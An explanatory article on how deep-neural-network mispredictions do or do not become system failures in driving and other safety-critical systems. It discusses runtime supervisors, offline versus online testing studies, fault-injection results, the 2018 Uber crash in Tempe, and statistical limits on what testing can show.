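# Model-level and system-level failures in deep learning systems, and what runtime supervisors change

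## The network, the system around it and the supervisor between them

A deep neural network (DNN) is a computer model that turns an input, such as an image, into a prediction, such as an object's name or a steering angle. Engineers train the model rather than writing the rule that links input to prediction. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, often millions of numbers, until the outputs come close to the right answers for a large collection of examples. A DNN usually reaches users as part of a product that also contains ordinary software, sensors, computers and sometimes motors and brakes. The whole product is a deep-learning-based system. Examples include driver assistance in cars and software that helps doctors read medical images.

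Such a system can fail at two levels. The DNN can make a misprediction, an output that is wrong or too far from the correct value. The system can also violate a requirement on the product as a whole, as when a car leaves its lane. Mispredictions often cause these violations, but many do no harm, and a system can fail even when its DNN works perfectly. To make mispredictions less likely to cause system failures, developers add a supervisor, a component that checks each prediction while the system runs and blocks those that look unreliable.

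### A car that keeps its lane

Lane keeping is a common test case in this research because the task is narrow and failures are easy to see. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) described DAVE-2, an influential early lane-keeping system they built at NVIDIA. They collected about 72 hours of human driving and paired camera images with the driver's steering commands at the same moments. Their DNN had about 250,000 parameters, while *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) reports that the DNNs now used to interpret sensor data have millions or billions.

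In use, the camera takes an image and the DNN computes a steering command from it. The car's controller carries out the command, the car moves, and the camera takes the next image from the new position. DAVE-2 processed 30 images per second.

The DNN's output therefore affects its next input, and Bojarski and colleagues had to allow for this in training. Human drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so a network trained only on their driving would have few examples of how to return there, and the car would slowly drift off the road. The team added images showing the road from off-centre positions, each with a steering command that would bring the car back within two seconds.

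*Scenario-based Compositional Verification* divides the loop into four components: the sensor, the perception DNN, the controller, and the dynamics, or how the vehicle moves in response. Real designs do not always separate perception from control. DAVE-2's network both interprets the image and chooses the steering, and its designers could not say which layers did which. In the radio-controlled model car used in *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021), the DNN outputs a number between −1 and +1, and a servo motor turns that number into a wheel angle of up to 25 degrees to either side. DAVE-2's network also outputs only a number, which other parts of the car turn into movement.

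### Faults, errors and failures

Long before DNNs steered cars, engineers had a vocabulary for such chains of cause and effect from dependability engineering, the study of when people can justifiably rely on a system. Researchers still cite the definitions in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the known or supposed cause of an error.

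A fault can lie dormant until some input activates it. Suppose a lane-keeping DNN was trained on too few images of foggy roads. The gap in its training has no effect on clear days, but in fog it leads to wrong values inside the network, which reach the output as a wrong steering command. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) analyzes a similar case mathematically. Its controller is guaranteed to be safe if perception is perfect, but not if a DNN supplies the perception, because the DNN may misplace the lane in fog.

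The wrong steering command is a failure of the network and a fault in the car. Avižienis and colleagues generalize this: a component's failure causes a fault in the system that contains it, and the chain from fault to error to failure starts again in that system.

| | In the network | In the car |
|---|---|---|
| **Fault** | Too few foggy roads in the training data | A wrong steering command from the network |
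| **Error** | Wrong values in the network's layers | Wheels at the wrong angle, car drifting sideways |
| **Failure** | A wrong steering command | The car crosses the lane marking |

The chain can break at any link. Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never reach the outside of a system. A redundant part may mask the error, a later value may overwrite it, or the system may never need the part of its state that is wrong. In the car, a good command for the next image can replace a bad one after a thirtieth of a second. Designers can also break the chain on purpose by building in ways to detect errors and recover from them, which is called *fault tolerance*. Supervisors are a form of fault tolerance.

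Machine-learning researchers use "error" to mean the distance between a prediction and the correct value, which is not what dependability engineers mean by it. "Prediction error" always has the machine-learning sense.

### Measuring failure at the two levels

Developers can test a DNN without a car. They feed it recorded images for which they already have the correct steering angle, known as the label or ground truth, and measure how far the predictions are from it. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, use the mean absolute error (MAE):

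$$\mathrm{MAE}(d) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |y_i - f(x_i)|$$

Here *d* is a driving sequence of *n* images, *x*ᵢ is one of the images, *f*(*x*ᵢ) is the DNN's prediction for it, and *y*ᵢ is the correct angle. A model-level failure occurs when MAE(*d*) ≥ ε. Test engineers choose the limit ε based on their knowledge of the domain, and may set different limits for straight roads, bends and bad weather. Haq and colleagues set ε at 2.5 degrees in an earlier study, which Stocco and colleagues replicated.

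An average error can stay within the limit even when one prediction is far off. With a limit of 2.5 degrees, for example, a sequence with errors of 1, 1, 1 and 6 degrees passes because the mean is 2.25. Researchers who study supervisors usually need to judge each prediction separately, so they count a single misprediction as a model-level failure.

A system-level failure is the violation of a requirement on the whole product. Stocco and colleagues express it as a measurable quality of the drive, such as speed or position on the road, exceeding a limit that may come from the width of the road, the law or a safety requirement. UN Regulation No 171 sets approval rules for systems that assist the driver with steering and speed. For example, an active system must ensure, within its stated operating conditions, that the vehicle does not unintentionally cross a lane marking. The manufacturer specifies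 the maximum sideways acceleration at which this holds, which may not exceed 3 m/s² for passenger cars and light vans. This requirement applies to the vehicle's motion and sets no limit on the error in a steering prediction.

Researchers set their own, different limits on how far a car may drift from the centre. Bojarski and colleagues counted an intervention in their simulator whenever the car was more than one metre from the centre of the lane. Haq and colleagues allowed about 1.5 metres. In *Mind the Gap!* the model car failed when it strayed from the centre line by more than half the width of the track. A car that drifts 1.2 metres off centre would fail under the first limit and pass under the second, even with the same DNN and predictions. This alone makes failure rates from different experiments hard to compare.

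In some products, a model-level failure is also a system-level failure. *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022) gives the example of an online image-labelling service whose classifier labelled a picture of a Black person as a gorilla. The service showed the label to the public unchecked, so the wrong label was itself a failure of the service. This holds only where the label is the finished product. If a doctor reviews a DNN's reading of a scan before anyone acts on it, the doctor can still catch the mistake, so a model failure need not become a system failure.

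### Why the right answer is missing during a drive

The labels in a test set come from a human driver. When the DNN drives, nobody provides a steering command to compare with its own. Old recordings cannot supply one, because each prediction affects where the car will be next, and no recording shows the road from exactly that position. Stocco and colleagues therefore call individual prediction errors "uncomputable" when the DNN is driving. Even in simulation, someone has to supply the reference. Bojarski and colleagues, for example, marked the centre of the lane by hand in each video frame that their simulator used.

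Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) describe the difficulty more generally in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. The set of all inputs on which a given DNN is correct can be defined, but they call that definition "purely theoretical", since drawing the boundary would require the right answer for every possible input. Other sensors sometimes offer a partial check, but for complex vision tasks Dario and colleagues see no straightforward alternative to a DNN. If another component could reliably compute the right answer at runtime, the designers would hardly need the DNN.

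The car's failure is easier to observe, but only after it has happened. A component meant to prevent the failure has to rely on signs that a prediction may be wrong.

### Where the supervisor sits

A DNN computes a prediction for every input, however strange. Weiss and Tonella (2021), in *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring*, contrast this with a person, who can say "I do not know". A lane-keeping network that receives a picture of a living room will still output a steering angle that looks like any other. A supervisor gives the system the option of not answering.

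The supervisor sits between the DNN and whatever uses the prediction. Depending on the design, it receives the input, the values inside the network's layers, the output, or some combination of these. Many supervisors use this data to compute an uncertainty score, which is meant to rise with the chance or size of a prediction error, and compare the score with a threshold. The controller receives an accepted prediction unchanged, so the car steers as it would without a supervisor. If the supervisor rejects the prediction, the controller never receives it, and a healing policy, the set of rules for what happens after a rejection, can bring the system to a safe state, for example by stopping the car slowly with its warning lights on.

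Dario and colleagues built a supervisor with several checks for an aircraft system that finds the runway in camera images. Before the DNN runs, one check compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the landing conditions the system was designed for. Another compares simple image properties, such as brightness, with those of the training images to look for out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the data the DNN learned from. After the DNN runs, a further check looks for unusual values in the layer just before the output, because a DNN can also be wrong about an image that looks ordinary.

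Some runtime monitors check the vehicle's behavior rather than the DNN's prediction. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) describe a long-established pattern in which a monitor switches between a capable controller that isn't fully trusted and a simple one that engineers consider safe. For their small rover, they defined a safety envelope that can limit its speed and distance from obstacles. Such a monitor can intervene without estimating whether the DNN's last output was correct.

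Related designs have reached the market. Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* describes the software in the Mercedes-Benz CLA as a learned driving system with a classical safety system running in parallel. In January 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that a "policy and safety evaluator" hands over to the simpler classical system when confidence is low, according to TechInformed's *CES 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang unveils autonomous vehicle and robotics push* (2026).

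### What Weiss and Tonella claim

In their 2022 paper, Weiss and Tonella wrote that the probability of "model-level faults" cannot realistically fall to zero in production. By this they mean mispredictions, which are faults from the perspective of the whole system. They also made a strong claim for supervisors, that if one monitors and wraps the DNN, these faults "do not propagate at the system level as system failures".

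*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) also starts from the premise that machine-learning components inevitably show "long-tail" faults, which appear only in rare situations, and therefore need a safety monitor beside them. It adds that the limited performance of such monitors remains a major bottleneck.

The part about propagation is more doubtful. Just before it, Weiss and Tonella say only that a supervisor increases the overall reliability of the system, a weaker claim that allows for some mispredictions getting through. A supervisor that relies on a score will accept a wrong prediction whenever the score is low, and the controller will then act on it. Weiss and Tonella also observe that researchers, with few exceptions, evaluate supervisors on the DNN alone, even though supervisors are meant to prevent system failures. Most such evaluations therefore do not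 test the claim directly.

A supervisor that rejected everything would make the claim true but would be useless. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* excludes this kind of solution for its own problem, giving "always brake and stop" as an example, and calls for corrections that interfere with normal driving as little as possible. A fair test of a supervisor has to count how much it reduces normal operation as well as the failures it prevents.

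Weiss and Tonella qualify this claim themselves. Bugs in the code and hardware problems can cause a system to fail even when its DNN has made no misprediction. A complex system also needs a properly designed healing policy, because several faulty components may interact in ways that compromise safety even with a supervisor in place.

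## When a wrong prediction becomes a system failure, and when it does not

A DNN's prediction can be right or wrong, and the system around it can stay safe or fail, which gives four combinations. Weiss and Tonella's claim about supervisors concerns only mispredictions that cause a system failure. The other three combinations limit what a supervisor can achieve. Blocking a harmless misprediction interrupts normal operation without preventing a failure. Checking predictions one at a time cannot prevent a failure in which every prediction looked acceptable.

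| | The system stays safe | The system fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction right** | Normal operation | Small errors add up through feedback, or another part of the system goes wrong |
| **Prediction wrong** | A later prediction corrects it, a filter weakens it, a redundant part overrides it, or the task does not depend on it | The error reaches the steering or brakes and nothing corrects it in time |

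"Right" here means within the stated tolerance.

### How a system absorbs a wrong prediction

The simplest protection against a bad command is a good one after it, which can undo much of the harm. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, point out that errors with no pattern over time may only make the car weave slightly around its intended path, but a steady bias to one side "inevitably leads to a crash" if it lasts long enough.

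Filtering changes the prediction before the car acts on it. If a controller averages the last five steering commands, a single command that is 5 degrees off shifts each of the next five averages by only 1 degree, which gives later commands time to compensate. With labels such as "car" or "pedestrian", a majority vote over five images removes one wrong label. Filtering also delays the response to real changes. When a real pedestrian appears, three images must be labelled correctly before the vote changes. At 20 images per second that takes 0.15 seconds, in which a car at 20 m/s travels 3 metres. Filtering also doesn't remove a steady bias, because the average of five equal errors is the same error.

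Redundancy means a second component can do the same job. A lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, may detect a parked car that the camera's DNN missed, and the system can brake if either one reports an obstacle. This doesn't help when both fail at once, which can happen in heavy rain or fog.

Some prediction errors do not affect what the system is doing. *MoDitector* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a perception module that misses a distant vehicle, which leads to no collision if that vehicle never affects the car's path. The direction of an error can matter as much as its size. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) notes that two lane changes can have the same numerical error although one is safe and the other hits a car in the next lane.

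A DNN's steering prediction can also differ from its label, the steering of a human driver, without being bad driving. Stocco and colleagues looked into four cases in which a small physical car drove safely although its DNN's error was above the limit. In one, the human had been correcting the car's course after taking a bend too fast, while the DNN steered almost straight, as it had learned to do on that kind of road. In another, the DNN began to steer left a few images before the human did.

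### Size and duration

A short calculation shows why the size of an error is a poor guide to its effect. Take a car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) on a straight road. If its direction of travel is off by an angle θ for a time *t*, it moves sideways by

$$y = v\,t\,\sin\theta$$

where *v* is its speed. With θ at 0.5 degrees, the car drifts at about 0.17 metres per second and is 1 metre off course after roughly 6 seconds. With θ at 5 degrees for 50 milliseconds, about one image at 20 images per second, it moves only 9 centimetres.

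If a tolerance of 2.5 degrees is applied to each prediction separately, only the 5-degree error counts as a misprediction, although the 0.5-degree error is the one taking the car out of its lane. A supervisor that caught every misprediction under this definition would reject the harmless 5-degree command and accept more than a hundred others that together cause the failure.

The formula treats the error as an error in the car's direction. An error in the angle of the front wheels takes the car off course faster, because the car keeps turning as long as the error lasts and the sideways distance grows with the square of time. In a simple geometric model, a car with 2.7 metres between its axles is 1 metre off course after about 1.2 seconds if its front wheels stay half a degree off at the same speed.

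The size of error a car can tolerate also depends on its speed. Haq and colleagues used this kind of arithmetic to derive their 2.5-degree limit in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021). They assumed a speed of 30 km/h and allowed 2.7 seconds, a cautious estimate of how long a driver takes to react and brake. In that time, an error of about 2.5 degrees moves the car 1 metre. At 20 m/s, the same calculation gives a limit of only 1.1 degrees, so a network that passes at town speeds could fail on a faster road with the same predictions.

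### How a system fails when its predictions look right

In an earlier paper, *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Haq and colleagues tested a DNN on images from one simulated road, and its steering error stayed below 1 degree throughout. When the same DNN drove that road, its small errors accumulated until the car was more than 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane.

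This build-up of errors requires a feedback loop. Haq and colleagues do not expect it in a system that only warns a human driver, because the system's predictions do not control the car. They consider tests on recorded images sufficient for that kind of product.

A system can also fail because of something other than the DNN. Many driving systems consist of separate modules. Perception finds the objects around the car, trajectory prediction estimates where they will go, planning chooses a path, and control turns the path into steering, throttle and braking. To determine which module was responsible for a collision, Wang and colleagues judged each one against the information it had received. Planning is at fault if its path runs into an object that the earlier modules had detected and whose movement they had estimated. Control is at fault if the car departs from the planned position or speed.

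They then ran two existing test generators, programs that search for dangerous traffic situations, on a modular driving system called Pylot. Each generator started from four basic scenarios and ran for six hours. AVFuzzer produced 98 collisions. Wang and colleagues traced 23 to planning alone, 2 to control alone, 9 to perception alone and 17 to trajectory prediction alone. The other 47 involved errors in more than one module. BehAVExplor produced 265 collisions, of which 190 involved several modules and only 12 came from planning or control alone. The proportions depend on the generator and on the tolerance set for each module, since a module counts as correct if its error stays below a set limit shortly before the crash. Still, both generators produced collisions in which perception and trajectory prediction had worked acceptably. Ordinary software bugs and hardware faults also cause failures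 of this kind.

### Does error on recorded images predict how a car drives?

If large errors usually caused failures and small ones did not, developers could judge a DNN on recorded images (offline testing) and skip most of the tests in which it drives a real or simulated car (online testing). Researchers have disagreed since 2018 about how well offline results predict online results.

Codevilla and colleagues trained 45 networks to steer in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, varying the training data, network design and training method. They measured each network's error on recordings, then had it attempt 25 trips in a town it had not seen in training. An automated expert handled throttle and brakes, so only the steering differed. The correlation between mean squared error and the share of completed trips had a magnitude of only 0.39, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means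 a perfect one. Error accounted for about 15% of the variation in driving success (0.39 squared).

Two networks that differed only in how the team balanced the training data had almost the same squared error in the new town (0.0065 and 0.0066), but the first completed 36% of its trips and the second 56%. In another pair with similar errors, one network crashed in every trial, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction, while the other completed most of its trips. A brief, large mistake in a bend barely changes an error averaged over thousands of images.

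The correlation rose sharply, to 0.77, when Codevilla and colleagues added images from two side cameras, facing 30 degrees left and right. Those images resemble what a car would record after turning away from its course, so they test whether the network can recover. Bojarski and colleagues had added off-centre images to DAVE-2's training data for the same reason. Changing the error measure also raised the correlation, to 0.61 with absolute error and 0.65 with a measure that only checks whether the network chose left, right or straight. Adding up errors over several images, which should reveal a steady bias, brought no improvement over absolute error.

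The team wanted to tell good networks apart, so it left out the half with the largest offline errors. Narrowing the range this way usually lowers a correlation, so the low figures look somewhat worse than they are. Offline error would have done better at the easier job of identifying very bad networks.

Haq and colleagues asked whether offline and online tests of a drive give the same result. They used publicly available steering networks, trained on real road images, in the commercial simulator PreScan. A drive failed offline if the mean error reached 2.5 degrees, and online if the car strayed about 1 metre or more from the centre of its lane. (Stocco and colleagues later gave this limit as 1.5 metres, the distance at which Haq and colleagues considered the car to have left its lane.) In the 2019 study, offline testing missed 22 of 46 failures for the network Autumn and 17 of 41 for Chauffeur.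 The 2021 study used 90 scenarios instead of 50 and added a third network, Komanda. Offline testing missed 40 of 76 failures for Autumn, 57 of 72 for Chauffeur and 53 of 76 for Komanda.

In the 2021 counts, drives that passed the offline test also failed not much less often than drives overall. Autumn failed 84% of all its drives and 75% of those that passed. For the other two networks, the difference was only about 4 percentage points. Exceeding the limit was a much clearer sign of failure, since 74 of the 76 drives with a mean error of 2.5 degrees or more failed. But these networks drove in a simulated world that differed from their training images, and each failed at least 80% of its drives overall. Developers would have less reason to expect a failure after a high offline error if the network rarely failed.

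Haq and colleagues also searched for conditions, such as road shape or weather, under which offline testing could replace the slower simulations, each of which took up to 20 or 30 minutes. Their best rule for predicting agreement between the two was right 71% of the time. The clearest rule for Autumn was that the two tests disagreed on curved roads in about 95% of cases.

### The replication

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella suspected that much of this disagreement came from how Haq and colleagues measured error. Averaging over a whole drive mixes the moments before a failure with long stretches of ordinary driving. If the error is 0.5 degrees for the first 57 seconds of a one-minute drive and 8 degrees for the last 3, the mean is under 0.9 degrees and the drive passes. The steering angles treated as correct also came from the simulator's autopilot, which has full information about the road and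 may have followed a quite different line from the DNN.

For their replication, Stocco and colleagues trained new versions of Autumn and Chauffeur for a small car on an 11-metre track, both in a simulator and on a physical copy. They calculated the error only over the 63 images from the 3 seconds before the car left the track. They labelled each image with the human steering angle from the most similar training image taken on the same part of the track. For comparison, they also repeated the original method, but only in the simulator.

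| Test by Stocco and colleagues | Network | Failures missed offline | Safe cases with error over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, whole drive | Autumn | 11 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Simulator, whole drive | Chauffeur | 9 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Simulator, last 3 seconds | Autumn | 2 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Simulator, last 3 seconds | Chauffeur | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Physical car, last 3 seconds | Autumn | 2 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
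| Physical car, last 3 seconds | Chauffeur | 2 of 18 | 5 of 18 |

These counts come from the study's tables, which differ from its text in places. For example, the text reports no missed failures for Chauffeur on the physical car, and the column totals for that test are consistent with the text. The discrepancies do not affect the main result, which is that the new method reduced missed failures in the simulator from 20 to 2.

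The replication therefore showed that a large error usually comes shortly before a failure, at least on this track. It did not restore confidence in average error as a test of a driving network, because the original averaging method still missed more than half of the failures. The researchers also did not recommend giving up online tests. *Mind the Gap!*, an earlier paper by the same team, found that steering predictions did not differ significantly between the simulated and the physical car, but the paths the cars took did. Image disturbances such as noise and blur also caused more frequent and more severe failures on the physical car.

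Aich and colleagues later found an even weaker link between prediction error and driving performance in more capable networks. They compared 82 variants of an end-to-end design called TransFuser, some using only camera images and others also using lidar. The models drove 36 routes in CARLA, averaging 1.5 km, among other traffic. Their driving score was the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for collisions and traffic violations. The left, right or straight measure that had reached 0.65 in 2018 had a correlation of only 0.22 with this score. Another 2018 measure, which counts errors that are large relative to the correct steering angle, reached 0.56.

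Aich and colleagues raised the correlation to 0.69 by giving more weight to errors on inputs where the network was uncertain. They estimated uncertainty by running the network several times with random parts switched off and measuring how much its outputs varied. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they used several separately trained networks instead. Their formula has tunable weights, which can make the correlation look higher than it would be on new models. On a small physical car driven outdoors, ordinary error in steering and throttle tracked the driving score more closely than the new measure did. The result still suggests that the errors that matter for driving cluster where a network is uncertain, and supervisors that use an uncertainty score rely on this.

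### Why hindsight makes prediction look easy

The replication examined the 3 seconds before a known failure. A component in a moving car has to judge from the current prediction whether a failure will follow. Knowing that most failures follow large errors is not enough to make that judgment, because large errors may also occur in many drives that end safely.

The experiment could not measure how often this happens. Of the drives that the team used, the ones that failed were exactly the ones with fog, blur or noise added to the images, so these data cannot show how many large errors a car would have survived. The 18 safe cases for each network also came from a single lap. Even if they had been independent, finding no excess error in 18 cases would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%.

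The problem gets worse as failures become rarer. Suppose one 3-second stretch in 10,000 leads to a failure, and a test flags every such stretch along with 1% of the safe ones. Per 10,000 stretches, it would flag about 101, of which 100 would be harmless. If it flagged safe stretches at the rate for Autumn on the physical car, 4 of 18, it would flag more than 2,200 harmless stretches for each one that leads to a failure.

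Some of the large errors may also have resulted from the drift rather than caused it, because by the last 3 seconds the car may already be off-centre and producing images that are rare in the training data. The errors were measured against human steering on a known track, and a car on a new road has no such reference. Supervisors trained directly on system failures try to avoid this problem by learning which signs come before a failure.

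### Adding errors on purpose

Another way to learn how often errors do harm is to create them. Wang and colleagues took 100 simulated scenarios that Pylot normally completed without trouble and added random noise to the output of one module at a time. In perception they enlarged, shrank or shifted the boxes that mark detected objects. In trajectory prediction and planning they moved points on the paths. They ran each test three times, with these average results:

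| Module disturbed | Small error | Moderate error | Extreme error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Perception** | 3% of runs failed (10% change) | 4% (20% change) | 19% (50% change) |
| **Trajectory prediction** | 1% (0.1 m) | 17% (0.5 m) | 45% (1 m) |
| **Planning** | 3% (0.1 m) | 15% (0.2 m) | 31% (0.5 m) |

Wang and colleagues report a 6% failure rate for moderate perception errors, but their three repeats average 4%. With either figure, moderate errors caused a failure in at most 17% of runs on average, and in at most 20% in any single repeat. Most of the added errors therefore did not cause system failures, even though they affected the module's output while the car was driving.

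This tolerance has limits, and it differs between modules. In the tests with extreme errors, moving points on the paths of other road users by up to 1 metre caused failures in almost half the runs, while changing the boxes around road users by up to half caused failures in about a fifth. The noise was also random. As Codevilla and colleagues argued for steering, random errors partly cancel out, and a real network is more likely to repeat a mistake about the same object in image after image. A perception module that consistently placed a cyclist half a metre too far to the right could do more harm than random errors of the same size.

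### The Uber crash of March 2018

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how a wrong prediction can get past several safeguards. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its investigation in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across the road. Uber's experimental driving system was controlling the vehicle, a modified Volvo XC90, with a human operator in the driver's seat. The road was dry and had street lighting, according to the NTSB.

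The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, according to the NTSB account quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*. It never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Its label for her kept changing, and Smart Cities Dive lists "vehicle" and "other" among the labels.

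A wrong label alone need not have been fatal, since a car should also avoid hitting a vehicle or a bicycle. But the software reset its tracking each time the label changed, according to *Blind Spot*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. This did more harm, because a system needs to compare an object's positions over time to work out where it is going. Without the earlier positions, the software could not establish that Herzberg was moving into the car's path. Later predictions normally give a system the chance to correct an earlier mistake, but here each change of label erased the information needed to do so.

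At 1.5 seconds before impact, with Herzberg partly in the car's lane, the system planned to steer around her as if she were standing still. With about 1.2 seconds left, it identified her as a moving bicycle on a collision course and dropped that plan.

The software still did not brake hard, because Uber's engineers had added a feature called "action suppression" that held back planned braking for one second. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the feature was meant to prevent extreme manoeuvres in response to false alarms. Filters like this protect a car from brief mispredictions, but this one delayed the response to a correct prediction.

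*Blind Spot* gives the car's speed in the final seconds as 40 miles per hour, or about 18 metres per second. A car braking hard from that speed, at an assumed 7 m/s², needs about 23 metres to stop. A rough calculation at constant speed shows how the available distance shrank:

| Time before impact | State of the system | Distance left |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | First detection | 100 m |
| 1.5 s | Plan to steer around a stationary object | 27 m |
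| 1.2 s | Collision course recognized, braking suppressed | 21 m |
| 0.2 s | Suppression ends, gradual slowdown begins | 4 m |

Hard braking 1.2 seconds before impact might not have stopped the car, but it would have greatly reduced the speed of the collision. Braking one second later would have made almost no difference.

The remaining safeguard was the human operator, who was watching a video on a mobile device, as Fortune (2019) reported. The operator began braking only after the collision. Uber had reduced the number of operators in each test vehicle from two to one less than five months before the collision.

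Uber later revised its software and told the NTSB that the new version would have identified Herzberg correctly and started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. At 40 miles per hour, a car travels about 72 metres in 4 seconds, roughly three times the distance Uber's car needed to stop.

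## Why prediction errors remain after training and testing

Uber revised its software after the Tempe crash, and developers can often correct an error once they know about it. Removing every error before a product goes into use is much harder. Some inputs do not contain enough information to determine the right answer, and others differ too much from the training data. Tests can establish that errors are rare only under conditions like those of the test, and the lowest error rate they can establish depends on the amount of testing.

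### Ambiguous inputs and gaps in training

Weiss and Tonella explain the two main sources of error with pictures of handwritten digits. One picture shows a shape that could be a 1 or a 4. This is an example of *aleatoric uncertainty*, which is randomness or ambiguity in what the model has to predict. Even an ideal model makes mistakes on such inputs. If 60% of the people who draw this exact shape mean a 1 and 40% mean a 4, the best answer is "1", which is wrong 40% of the time.

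Two other pictures illustrate *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from imperfect training or an imperfect model design. One has a slightly altered background, and the other shows a 4 written as the Roman numeral IV. A person can easily read both, but a network that never received such images in training may get them wrong. Better training data and a better design would in theory remove this uncertainty, but Weiss and Tonella consider that impossible in most real applications because there are too many possible inputs and design choices to cover.

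A network can have difficulty with an image that is not ambiguous. In *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022) ran an ordinary classifier on the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They selected the 300 images for which the network spread its prediction most evenly over several digits, and judged only 18 of them potentially ambiguous. The rest included clear digits that the network had difficulty classifying and images that showed no valid digit.

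The two kinds of uncertainty call for different remedies. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a network used to detect cancer in ultrasound images. If it misclassifies an implant as suspicious because its training data contained few implants, a doctor can label the image and developers can add it to the training data. If the image does not show enough to decide, more training will not help, but examining the patient further might. Aleatoric uncertainty is therefore irreducible only for a given set of inputs. For example, adding a sensor to a car that relies on a single camera may reduce the uncertainty.

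### New conditions, rare events and deliberate deception

Developers usually test a network on a hold-out set, which is collected data that they kept out of training and which tends to have the same gaps as the training data. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) collects examples from medicine. Networks that find polyps, small growths in the bowel, detected significantly fewer after a change of clinic or lighting, even though their developers had used training methods meant to prevent this. Networks for diagnosing skin cancer did poorly on skin tones that were rare in their training data, and networks for detecting an eye disease did poorly with unfamiliar imaging equipment.

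Rare events are a problem even if conditions never change. An event that occurs in one image in a million has a 37% chance of being absent from a million randomly collected images. If it does appear, it may appear only once or twice, which leaves little data for training or testing. Weiss and Tonella mention a self-driving car that crashed because it did not recognize an overturned truck.

An *adversarial input* is an ordinary input that an attacker has changed slightly to make a particular network give a wrong answer. The past rate of such errors is a poor guide to their future rate, because an attacker who finds a change that works can use it repeatedly.

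Testers of conventional software often look for unusual cases by automatically generating many inputs. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues argue that this approach does not carry over to DNNs. Generating images that represent everything a camera may encounter would require a model of all that variation, and building one would be as hard as training a network that never fails on new data.

### What an average error rate hides

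In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) estimate a network's performance separately for each situation, such as rain at night. They trained YOLOv12-Large, a recent object detector, on BDD100K, a large set of road images. They then counted how many of the people in the set's 10,000 validation images the detector found.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
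| **All images** | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
| **Clear, daytime** | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
| **Rain, night** | 218 | 157 | 58% |
| **Fog, dawn or dusk** | 5 | 17 | 23% |

The overall share of people detected is a good guide to performance on clear days but a poor one to performance in fog, because the foggy group contains only 22 of the 24,650 people. If the detector had missed all 22, the overall share would have fallen by only 0.02 percentage points. The group is also too small for a precise estimate of performance in fog. Even if the 22 cases were independent, detecting 5 of them would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 8% to 45%.

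The high number of misses in clear weather does not mean a car with this detector would hit a third of all pedestrians. The count gives a distant, mostly hidden person the same weight as a nearby one in full view, and a moving car receives many images of the same person.

Herd and colleagues handle small groups by adding two imaginary observations to each situation, one success and one failure. The estimated detection rate for people in fog at dawn or dusk becomes 6 out of 24, or 25%. The test set contained only one truck on a foggy night, which the detector missed, so the estimate there is one third instead of zero. The method also reports how much of each estimate rests on the imaginary observations: 8% for the 22 people in fog and 67% for the single truck. Engineers can then distinguish situations where the detector is known to be weak from those they have hardly tested. To calculate an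 overall figure, the method weights each situation by how often it is expected to occur.

This approach quickly runs out of data, because ten conditions with three possible values each would produce 59,049 situations, more than twice the number of people in the test. Errors may also cluster within a situation, for example among people who wear dark clothes at night. Situations that nobody thought to list get no estimate.

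Adding different kinds of error together can also mislead. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a component that has to intervene when a car's planned movement is dangerous. The component can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. If a log doesn't record which kind of failure happened, assessors may reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to use the log cautiously.

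### What a test without errors can establish

Suppose a network makes no errors on *n* independent test inputs. If its true error rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest error rate that still gives the result a 5% chance is the 95% upper bound:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication in their patients.

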